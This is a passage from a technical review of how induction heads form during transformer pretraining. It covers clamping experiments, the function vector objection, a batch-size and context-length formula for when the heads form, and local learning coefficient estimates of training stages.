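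The previous-token head is the only part of the circuit that might form earlier, because the induction head needs its output. However, the available timings suggest that it gives limited warning. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracked 22 checkpoints each of two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. Previous-token attention formed sharply between 1 and 4 billion tokens, and the induction heads began to form at about 2 billion.

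The same study also ran a preregistered test of whether the weights can be used to predict which head will become the previous-token head. This is a stronger kind of prediction, and it failed, at least with the spectral measures the study used.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) measured when previous-token and induction heads formed in three models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia, both milestones came at about 6 billion tokens. In OLMo, another open model, the induction milestone came at 23 billion tokens, well before the previous-token milestone at 117 billion. But the previous-token milestone requires 30 strong heads, and a single one may have been enough for the induction circuit much earlier, so a forecaster needs to know when the first usable head forms.

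The gap between 6 and 23 billion tokens also shows why a forecast can't simply reuse the formation point from another model. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that batch size and context size shift this point, and fitted an equation to it. Other researchers have used the previous-token head to make forecasts for individual runs.

Some models may not need a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that in GPT-2, an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head then attends to the position after each copy. Someone watching only for previous-token heads could miss an induction circuit that formed this way.

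False alarms are hard to count with these data. The one-layer models never went through the transition, but their architecture distinguishes them before training starts. Better controls would have the same architecture as the models that did, and lack only the incentive to copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained a model roughly like this by excluding from the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair, which was 31.7% of the training tokens. This reduces the pressure to form induction heads without strictly preventing them, and the main results use one seed. Still, many such runs could show how often a warning sign appears without the ability developing.

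### Why the drop is sudden

If the previous-token head comes first, one might expect the rest of the circuit to follow soon after. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a method they call clamping to test which parts of the circuit delay the others. At every training step, they replaced part of the network's internal activity with what a perfect version of that part would produce, and let the network learn the rest.

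They used a small task that requires induction. The network sees a picture of a handwritten character and its label, then a second picture and its label, then one of the two pictures again, and has to give the matching label. The labels are random in each sequence, so the network can't memorise which picture has which label. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs.

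The model first learned to guess between the two labels it had seen, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of about 0.69. The loss stayed there, then fell abruptly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

#### Three factors that multiply

A toy model shows how a plateau can arise without any single slow part. Suppose the network has to learn three quantities whose product must reach a target, with the loss

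$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,(1 - abc)^2$$

Singh and colleagues use vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the effect. If all the quantities still being learned are at 0.1 and the clamped ones are at their correct value of 1, the loss is as follows, against 0.5 at the start:

| Still being learned | Clamped | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | none | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| a and b | c | 0.01 | 0.490 |
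| a | b and c | 0.1 | 0.405 |

When none of the three quantities has been fully learned, learning each one a tenth of the way barely changes the loss. The gradient on each quantity is also multiplied by the other two, so each grows slowly until the others have grown. The same kind of mutual acceleration occurs in the network of multiplied sums that Barak and colleagues analysed for parity. When only one quantity is left to learn, the loss falls smoothly and exponentially, with no plateau. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for parts of the circuit that are learned smoothly once everything else is clamped.

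#### Clamping the real circuit

| What they clamped | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Where one previous-token head attends | plateau and drop much as before |
| All the work of the first layer | a sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The copying of the label to the output | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
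| The matching, including the first layer's part in it | smooth exponential fall |
| The first layer and the copying | a more nearly exponential fall |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, another matches the query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. Researchers had mostly concentrated on matching and assumed copying was easy.

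The second row of the table matters most for forecasting. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the first step left the plateau in place. So, at least in this network, seeing that pattern appear would not show that the drop was close, because two other subcircuits and part of the first were still unfinished. (Forcing all eight first-layer heads into the pattern made learning much slower, probably because some of them help with the copying.)

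Clamping also explained why some changes to the data delay the drop. Increasing the number of character classes slowed only the matching, and increasing the number of labels slowed only the copying. Either change delayed the transition in the full network. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore make induction heads form later in language models, but they did not test this.

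They also compared clamping with progress measures. For each checkpoint of a normal run, they made one part of the circuit perfect and measured the loss, much as Nanda and colleagues did by keeping only the key frequencies. The measures for both parts they tried changed abruptly, but clamping during training revealed that one of the parts, copying, develops smoothly on its own. In an ordinary run the other parts hold it back, and its measure jumps along with them. They argue that progress measures are therefore correlational, even when each measurement includes an ablation, because the measures don't show whether a part's development drives the rest of the network.

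This is a problem for anyone who wants a smooth signal beneath the jump, because the smooth curves exist only in modified runs, and researchers must already know the finished circuit to design the modifications. Singh and colleagues still see a possible use for prediction. Each isolated subcircuit learns much faster than the whole network, so a developer could train the parts separately to see how a change in the data affects them, without waiting for a full run. So far, Singh and colleagues have shown only that the parts and the whole slow down together, and they have not predicted the training step at which the jump occurs.

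The experiments also show that deleting single heads can hide what those heads do. Several induction heads formed, and together they did more than any one of them. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, but the network also kept about 98% without it. Deleting any other head had almost no effect, so from single deletions alone, Singh and colleagues would have concluded that most of these heads did nothing. When they trained networks with only one head active in the second layer, each of the eight heads could learn the task, though it took longer.

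Singh and colleagues ran all these experiments on a laptop and computed the loss only on the final label. A network trained on ordinary text has many other things to learn at the same time, so the three subcircuits are a well-tested explanation for this task but still a hypothesis for language models.

### The function vector objection

Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much the loss falls between early and late tokens. Most people use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which a model sees a few worked examples in its prompt and then does the same task on a new input. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that the heads that matter for few-shot learning are mostly not induction heads.

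Yin and Steinhardt use the name function vector heads for attention heads that produce a compact code for a task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Adding the code to a model's internal activity can make the model do the task without useful examples. To find these heads, they take a prompt with ten examples and shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure how much this raises the model's score for the right answer.

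They compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the rest. But the groups are related, since function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This overlap in behaviour had confounded earlier experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt deleted the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they deleted random heads, as others had found. In models with more than a billion parameters, though, deleting induction heads did about as much damage as deleting random ones when they spared any head that was also among the top function vector heads. Deleting function vector heads hurt accuracy badly even when they spared the top induction heads. In the smallest model, the two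 kinds of head mattered about equally.

The objection seriously weakens the broad hypothesis that induction heads do most in-context learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for that, and it came from a measure that turns out to track a different ability from few-shot learning. The objection weakens the rest of their case much less. In models with 345 million parameters or more, Yin and Steinhardt found that deleting induction heads affected the difference between early and late loss more than deleting function vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew. The smeared-key experiment and the ablations of small attention-only models don't depend on few-shot learning.

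In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of deletion changed the loss difference much more than deleting random heads, which is awkward for both sides. Olsson and colleagues had found large effects in small models, but their clearest results came from attention-only models, and Yin and Steinhardt replaced heads with their average output instead of with zero. Nobody has worked out how much of the disagreement these differences explain.

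The boundary between the two kinds of head is not sharp either. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that copy random text but also attend to the matching word in a translation, or to earlier examples of the same category. Some of these might well count as function vector heads on the later test. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes "concept-level" induction heads that copy whole words or phrases by meaning and are mainly responsible for tasks such as translating a word. Ordinary induction heads are vital for copying nonsense, and when Feucht and colleagues removed them, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. So "induction head" covers more than one mechanism, and a prefix-matching score on random tokens is designed to pick up only the heads that copy literally.

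For prediction, when the two kinds of head develop matters more than what each one does. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector scores began to rise only at around step 16,000 and climbed gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept improving throughout training. It never jumped suddenly, so there was no jump for the bump to predict. A forecaster who assumed that in-context learning had finished developing when the bump ended would have stopped monitoring it far too early.

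Many of the eventual function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, in which case the bump would be an early precondition for few-shot learning. Alternatively, these heads may do several jobs at once, and their induction scores may fall as their attention spreads over the other jobs, but Yin and Steinhardt think this fits their ablations less well. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop. If they do, induction heads would not be a cause of function vector heads, and the 15,000 steps between the two would not be a lead time.

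## Predicting when induction heads form from batch size and context length

The bump in the training loss appears only once induction heads are already forming, but a developer can estimate the timing before training starts. In *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) fitted a formula for this that uses only the batch size (here, the number of text sequences in each training step) and the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). They presented a revised version of the paper, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

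In earlier work, Olsson and colleagues estimated that induction heads form after billions of training tokens, but Aoyama and Wilcox later found formation points from 64 million to 2 billion. They suspected that the training settings explained much of the difference.

### Finding the formation point

Aoyama and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch, each on 1 billion tokens of English web text. The main model has two layers, eight attention heads per layer and 50 million parameters, which makes it small enough to train many times. They tried batch sizes from 4 to 512 with a context of 1,024 tokens, and contexts from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch size of 16. They also trained versions with 125 and 350 million parameters, each with seven combinations of settings, and analysed six public Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

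They saved 30 checkpoints in each of their own runs, 1 million tokens apart early on and 100 million apart after the first 100 million tokens. At each checkpoint they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head. The curve of these scores is flat at first, then rises steeply and levels off. They fitted three connected straight lines to it and took the joint between the first two, where the rise starts, as the formation point. Finding this point requires the rest of the curve.

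Induction heads never formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues excluded those runs and fitted the formula to the remaining 35 models.

### The formula

The number of training tokens at which the heads form is

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the context size. Each update uses $B \times C$ tokens, so the number of updates is

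$$U = \frac{N}{BC} = T\,B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62}$$

For a batch of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, $16^{0.63} \approx 5.7$ and $1024^{0.38} \approx 13.9$, so the formula gives about 46 million tokens. At 16,384 tokens per update, induction heads should start to form after about 2,800 updates.

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before induction heads form by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Doubling the context length cuts the updates by about 35% and raises the tokens by about 30%. The heads therefore don't form after a fixed number of tokens or updates, which may be why the earlier estimates disagreed.

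Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed. When Aoyama and colleagues added it to the fit, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.13. That interval is fairly wide, so a model 100 times as large could need anywhere from 0.55 to 1.8 times as many updates. If size doesn't matter, a developer could find when induction heads form in a small model and expect the same timing in a larger one trained with the same settings.

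Research on individual training examples suggests why such a simple formula could work. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, with no burst around the jump. The heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples in the critical window masked. If the timing depended on a few particular examples, batch size and context length would predict it poorly.

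### How well it fits

The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed formation points is less impressive than it looks. The observed points span more than two orders of magnitude in tokens, so a formula can be off by a third on many runs without lowering the correlation much. Cross-validation is a harder test. In each of five splits, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the other seven. The share of variation explained, $R^2$, ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

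They also retrained six combinations of settings with two more seeds each. If their averages are base-10 logarithms of the number of updates, which is the only reading that fits the rest of the results, they can be compared directly with the formula:

| Batch size | Context size | Observed updates (average of three seeds) | Updates from the formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | −23% |
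| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | −2% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | −13% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | −37% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | +34% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | −5% |

Some of these errors may come from the spacing of the checkpoints. With a batch size of 128, the formula gives about 170 million tokens and the observed point is about 127 million, but there were no checkpoints between 100 and 200 million. The error at a context length of 2,048 is harder to explain this way, because the checkpoints were only 10 million tokens apart and the predicted and observed points differ by more than 30 million.

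The exponents also depend on which runs go into the fit. The batch exponent for updates is −0.37 in the main fit and −0.47 in the fits to the six retrained combinations. In the first version of the paper it was −0.51, and Aoyama and colleagues rounded both exponents to −0.5 to get the simpler formula $U = T/\sqrt{BC}$. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports −0.33 from experiments that mixed repeated passages into the training text. These values are close enough to support the general pattern, but the differences matter for extrapolation. Raising the batch size from 16 to 1,024 cuts the number of updates to 21% of its original value with an exponent of −0.37, and to 12% with −0.51.

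#### Long contexts

The formula predicts that longer contexts always reduce the number of updates needed, but the table suggests that this effect fades. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have cut the updates by 35%, but it cut them by only about 11%. In further runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed later at the largest contexts than at somewhat shorter ones.

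Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context helps by providing more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, but hinders by giving a head more positions to search. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a simplified task in which attention has to pick out the relevant positions, and found that it emerges faster with shorter sequences. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also reports that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads. If the helpful effects level off while the search keeps getting harder, the formula holds only up to some context size. Aoyama and colleagues call this account plausible but unproven. The limit is serious for anyone applying the formula to modern models, which often have contexts far longer than 4,096 tokens.

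### Heads or behaviour

The formula predicts when induction heads form, but the behaviour they support can appear later. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to an associative recall task, which tests the model's answers rather than its attention. They measured accuracy, which is how often the model ranks the right token first, and the right token's average rank.

For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, these fits estimate that accuracy starts to improve at about 9,200 updates and average rank at about 3,400. The heads start to form at roughly 2,800. Accuracy also falsely suggested that a model trained with a batch size of 512 never learned the task, although its average rank improved abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues described this problem with all-or-nothing scores.

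### When the heads form at all

Changing the batch size mostly affects when the prefix-matching score starts to rise. Changing the context size affects both when the rise starts and how steep it is. Aoyama and colleagues call a change in the start "shifting" and a change in the steepness "slanting". To separate the two effects, they kept both settings fixed and changed the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition gave a higher final score, but the rise started at the same point. They concluded that the number of tokens per update determines when the rise starts, and the amount of repetition determines how steep it is.

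Induction heads do not form when the training text has too little repetition. In the web text, more than 95% of 16-token sequences contained no repeated pair, so learning to copy would have helped the models very little. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 16, the formula still predicts that the heads form at about 9 million tokens, but they had not formed after 1 billion. Used on its own, the formula would therefore wrongly predict induction heads in such a run.

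#### Frequency and reliability

Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat sat and the cat ran", the second "the" and the second "cat" are repeats, so the frequency is 2/7. The second "the" is followed by "cat" again, but the second "cat" is followed by "ran" instead of "sat", so the reliability is 1/2.

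Researchers generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text, set the frequency and reliability to chosen values, and trained one model for each of 50 combinations. A clear boundary separated the combinations where induction heads formed from those where they did not. Lowering either frequency or reliability far enough prevented the heads from forming.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. At 10% frequency, induction heads formed at every reliability above 10%. At 10% reliability, they never formed, however often tokens repeated. Text with 10% frequency and 50% reliability contains as many repeated pairs as text with 50% frequency and 10% reliability, but only the first produced induction heads. A likely reason is that in the second text, copying the token that followed last time is wrong 90% of the time.

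This boundary doesn't carry over to natural text. At a context of 64 tokens, the web text has an average frequency of about 17% and a reliability of 7%, which puts it on the side of the boundary where induction heads shouldn't form, but they formed anyway. The generator applied the same repetition rate to every token, while real repetition may be concentrated in certain words or documents. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how realistic their method is.

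Dong also found that induction formed only when repeated passages made up a large enough share of the training mix. With a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, it formed in none of 12 runs when the share was 26% or less, but in four of five runs at 28%. A 20% share was too low even with a batch size that supplied eight times as many tokens. The threshold fell to about 17% for a 410-million-parameter model, so model size may affect whether the heads form even if it has no effect on when they do. However, the original Pythia models formed induction heads without any added passages, so the exact percentages probably depend on Dong's setup.

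#### Invented languages

To find out which other properties of a language matter, Aoyama and colleagues invented nine languages that differed in three ways:

- whether each word affects which word comes next;
- whether words fall into categories that behave alike, as nouns and verbs do;
- whether word frequencies are uniform, follow a bell curve or follow Zipf's law, the pattern in natural language where a few words are very common and most are rare.

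They trained on each language at three levels of repetition. With 10% frequency and 10% reliability, no language produced induction heads. With 90% of each, every language in which words affect their successors produced them, and no other language did. At the middle level, with 10% frequency and 30% reliability, the only language to produce them combined dependence between neighbouring words, categories and Zipfian frequencies, as natural language does.

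The results for languages without dependence between words are less secure. Those models had low prefix-matching scores, but at the highest level of repetition they did well on the other measures, including associative recall. Aoyama and colleagues could not explain this and suggest that induction may have another mechanism. If so, a model could learn to do induction without the event whose timing the formula predicts.

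### What the formula leaves for internal measures

The formula is closer to a forecast than any of the grokking signals, because it predicts when induction heads will form before training starts. It still falls short of a forecast because Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to finished runs and gave no error range for new ones, and the runs held out in cross-validation came from the same range of settings as the rest. It also covers only one ability. Fitting a similar formula for another ability would take many completed runs in which that ability appeared, so developers can't use this method to anticipate an ability that no model has shown before.

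Predicting when induction heads form from batch size and context length requires little understanding of the network. Researchers needed to know about the induction circuit to define this event, but the same curve fitting would work for any score that stays flat and then rises.

A mechanistic measure is therefore worth computing only if it predicts when induction heads form better than this formula does. High correlation across runs with different settings isn't enough, because if a larger batch makes every part of the network develop in fewer updates, almost any internal quantity will appear to predict the formation point. The formula already captures that effect and requires no measurements of the network's internals.

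More informative tests look at cases that the formula can't distinguish. It predicts the same formation time for every seed, although the standard deviation between seeds was between 2 and 16% in the six retrained combinations. It also ignores the learning rate, which *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* found to affect the timing. The formula even predicts a formation time for runs in which the heads never form. An internal measure that stayed flat in those runs would provide information that batch size and context size cannot.

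## The local learning coefficient and stages of training

Researchers can use the formula for induction heads to date only an event that someone has already defined. But they can compute the local learning coefficient (LLC) without knowing what a network is about to learn, because the calculation uses only the weights and the loss. The LLC measures how many ways the weights can change without raising the loss, and a lower value means more ways. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different weights can compute the same function, such as neural networks.

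### The volume of nearby low-loss weights

Suppose a network's weights $w^*$ are at a minimum of the loss. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that minimum, and call the volume they fill $V(\varepsilon)$. The volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, and the LLC, written $\lambda$, describes how fast:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

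Here $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. In simple cases $m = 1$ and the logarithm drops out.

For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The "volume" is the length of that interval, $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With the loss $w^4$, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4.

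| Loss | Interval at ε = 0.01 | Interval at ε = 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 1/2 |
| $100w^2$ | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1/4 |
| does not depend on $w$ | unlimited | unlimited | 1 | 0 |

The LLC depends on the power with which the loss rises, not on its steepness, so $100w^2$ has the same LLC as $w^2$ even though it is much steeper. When the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a different weight, the LLCs of the terms add up, so $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1$. The loss $(u+v)^2$ has two weights but an LLC of only 1/2, because raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

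If the loss curves upward like $w^2$ in every direction, a network with $d$ weights has the maximum LLC, $d/2$. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights determined by the data.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, which they revised in 2025, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used an estimator that Lau and colleagues had introduced:

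$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

The term $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random weights near $w^*$. The probability of drawing particular weights is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the draws favour low loss, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ controls how close they stay to $w^*$.

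Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the procedure for drawing these weights, resembles a short, noisy training run that starts at the checkpoint. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples, pulls them slightly back towards the checkpoint and adds a little random noise. The estimate is the average loss over many such steps minus the loss at the checkpoint, all multiplied by $n\beta$. If the weights can move in many ways without affecting the loss, the noise raises the loss only a little and the estimate is low.

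The one-weight examples confirm the formula. With the loss $w^2$ and no localisation, the draws follow a normal distribution with variance $1/(2n\beta)$, so their average loss is also $1/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. The same calculation for $w^4$ gives 1/4.

Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint of their 3-million-parameter language model, which took about 200 GPU-hours. They later used fewer chains and reduced this to about 2 TPU-hours per training run.

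### The free energy argument

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect abrupt changes, but the argument concerns Bayesian inference, not ordinary training. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities with each new example. A region of weight space ends up with high probability if it contains many settings that fit the data well.

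After $n$ examples, weights whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the region's minimum have lost most of their probability. The region's total is therefore about $e^{-n\ell_n(w^*)}$ times the volume of weights within $1/n$ of the minimum, which is about $(1/n)^\lambda$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the leading terms of Watanabe's free energy formula:

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

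The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. The first term is lower when accuracy is higher, and it grows in proportion to $n$. The second is higher when the LLC is higher, but it grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

If solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A's and an LLC 10 higher, the two are equally probable when $0.01n = 10\log n$, or at about $n = 9{,}100$ examples.

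| Examples | B's advantage in fit | B's penalty for its higher LLC | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | A |
| 8,000 | 80 | 90 | A |
| 9,118 | 91 | 91 | equal |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92 | B |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | B |

Because these numbers are logarithms of probabilities, the switch is fast. If the terms left out of the formula are equal for A and B, the odds favour A by about 19,000 to 1 at 8,000 examples and B by about 2,700 to 1 at 10,000.

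In principle, the same calculation could forecast the switch, but it needs the loss and LLC of B, which nobody can measure before some network has found B. The $n$ in the formula is also a number of examples, whereas a forecast needs a number of training steps. Gradient descent follows one setting of the weights at a time rather than covering all regions at once. Hoogland and colleagues call the link to ordinary training an analogy. They support it with work by Chen and colleagues on small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and reconstruct it), where both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data. The estimated LLC changed suddenly at these switches.

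### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two models. One was a language model, a two-layer transformer without MLPs trained on ordinary text. The other was a regression transformer with about 50,000 parameters. Each input was a list of example pairs $(x, y)$ that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the model had to predict the next $y$.

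They smoothed each LLC curve and looked for plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of the training step is close to zero. Each plateau marks a boundary between two developmental stages. They then searched each stage for changes in what the model did and how it computed:

| Stage of the language model | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | predicts each token from the current one alone (bigrams) |
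| LM2 | 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of several tokens (n-grams) and starts to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads form, while the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form and the in-context learning score drops |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | none found |

Networks change throughout training, so a search within each stage is likely to find some change. The match is most convincing at the boundary between LM1 and LM2, where two separate measurements change direction. At about this boundary, the model's predictions are closest to those of a pure bigram model, with a loss only 0.3 above the lowest possible on that comparison. Deleting the positional embedding, which encodes each token's position, makes a noticeable difference only from this point on.

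Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five seeds. In three seeds, the late period split into further stages. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from such splits in the main run because the late estimates are noisy.

The regression transformer also went through five stages. Up to step 1,000, it learned to predict a value near zero regardless of the examples, which is the best guess for a model that ignores them. It learned to use the examples between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Over the next two stages, which ended at step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its normalisation layers shrank to zero. The LLC fell sharply during this period, perhaps because the output no longer depended on many of the parameters. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage.

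In the regression transformer, the loss curve alone clearly showed two of the four boundaries. The LLC added more information in the language model, where the loss curve did not clearly show the boundaries.

#### Comparison with curvature

Researchers usually describe the shape of a loss landscape with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The Hessian cannot distinguish the minimum of $w^4$ from a weight that has no effect on the loss, because the second derivative is zero in both cases. The local learning coefficient (LLC) does distinguish them, with a value of 1/4 for $w^4$ and 0 for the weight that has no effect.

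For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the Hessian's largest eigenvalues (the curvature in the most sharply curved directions) and its trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues). These statistics revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising, and from about step 120,000, the curvature rose while the LLC fell. They did not report this comparison for the language model.

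### An early sign in the second stage

The observation most relevant to forecasting is that the heads that will become previous-token heads and induction heads start to compose during LM2. The later heads begin to read from the directions that the earlier ones write to. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the induction circuit are in place before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

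They measured this with a composition score, which one can calculate from the weights alone. If $W$ is the matrix that determines what a first-layer head writes and $M$ is the matrix that determines what a second-layer head looks for, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert MW \rVert}{\lVert M \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

where the bars denote the overall size of a matrix. If a head writes in a single direction and the later head reads only that direction, the score is 1. If the later head reads only directions at right angles to it, the score is 0.

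The composition begins by step 6,500, at least 2,000 steps before the stage in which the induction heads' prefix-matching scores rise. It is less clear that the composition precedes the previous-token heads. These form in LM3, but some first-layer heads already attend slightly more to the previous token during LM2.

Hoogland and colleagues identified the relevant heads by the roles they later took on. The model has eight heads in each layer, so there are 64 possible pairs, and an observer during training would not know which ones matter. A rule such as "warn when any pair exceeds a threshold" would avoid this problem, but they propose no threshold and have no control runs in which the circuit fails to form. The start of composition was not visible in the LLC, because it came partway through a stage and no plateau marks it, so finding it required prior knowledge of the induction circuit.

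### Finding a plateau during training

Hoogland and colleagues present the local learning coefficient (LLC) as an alternative to the progress measures of Barak and colleagues and of Nanda and colleagues, because it can detect a change before anyone understands the mechanism.

However, an observer can recognise a plateau only after the curve has left it. A peak, for example, is identifiable only once the LLC starts to fall. Hoogland and colleagues also fitted the smoothed curve to the whole run, so the position of each boundary depends on later data. The boundaries shift with checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for a slope "near zero", and whether the curve is plotted against steps or their logarithm. Once these choices are fixed, the method finds the stages automatically, so a version that uses only past checkpoints is conceivable. But a plateau would indicate only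 that some stage is ending, not what comes next or how long it will take.

The theory behind the stages also has gaps, because the LLC is a property of a minimum of the loss and a network in training is usually not at one. The sampler could therefore move to weights with lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by using strong localisation, but they don't know why this works. They suggest that the estimator may be measuring a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a minimum.

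The free energy argument describes moves to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC. It does not fully explain LM3 or the later regression stages, in which the LLC falls. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full account as an open problem.

Hoogland and colleagues' evidence is correlational, despite the word "drives" in their title, and they call for future work to establish a causal connection. For example, one could penalise changes in the LLC during training and check whether the induction circuit still forms.

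### How far to trust the estimates

The sampler needs a suitable step size, temperature and localisation strength. If the steps are too large, the estimate diverges, and if they are too small, the sampler doesn't explore enough before it stops. If the localisation is too weak, the weights move away to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. Hoogland and colleagues again relied on hindsight, tuning their settings on final checkpoints and then checking some earlier ones. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tried many settings on a few runs and looked for a range in which the estimate no longer depended on the step size.

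Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so these estimates can't be checked directly. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) instead compares five sampling methods on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row and whose exact LLCs are known. The networks had about 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

Every method's estimates were accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its estimates diverged. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks in the correct order of LLC. This order matters more than the exact values when tracking the LLC over training.

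Hoogland and colleagues used plain SGLD to estimate the LLC for their stages. In small networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD was accurate at less degenerate solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. Because the error varies with the LLC itself, it could distort the shape of the LLC curve. In a four-layer transformer, plain SGLD also failed to give consistent LLC curves for an attention head, while RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD succeeded. When the steps were too large, the preconditioned version returned obviously invalid numbers, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong ones. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a preconditioned sampler of this kind on transformers.

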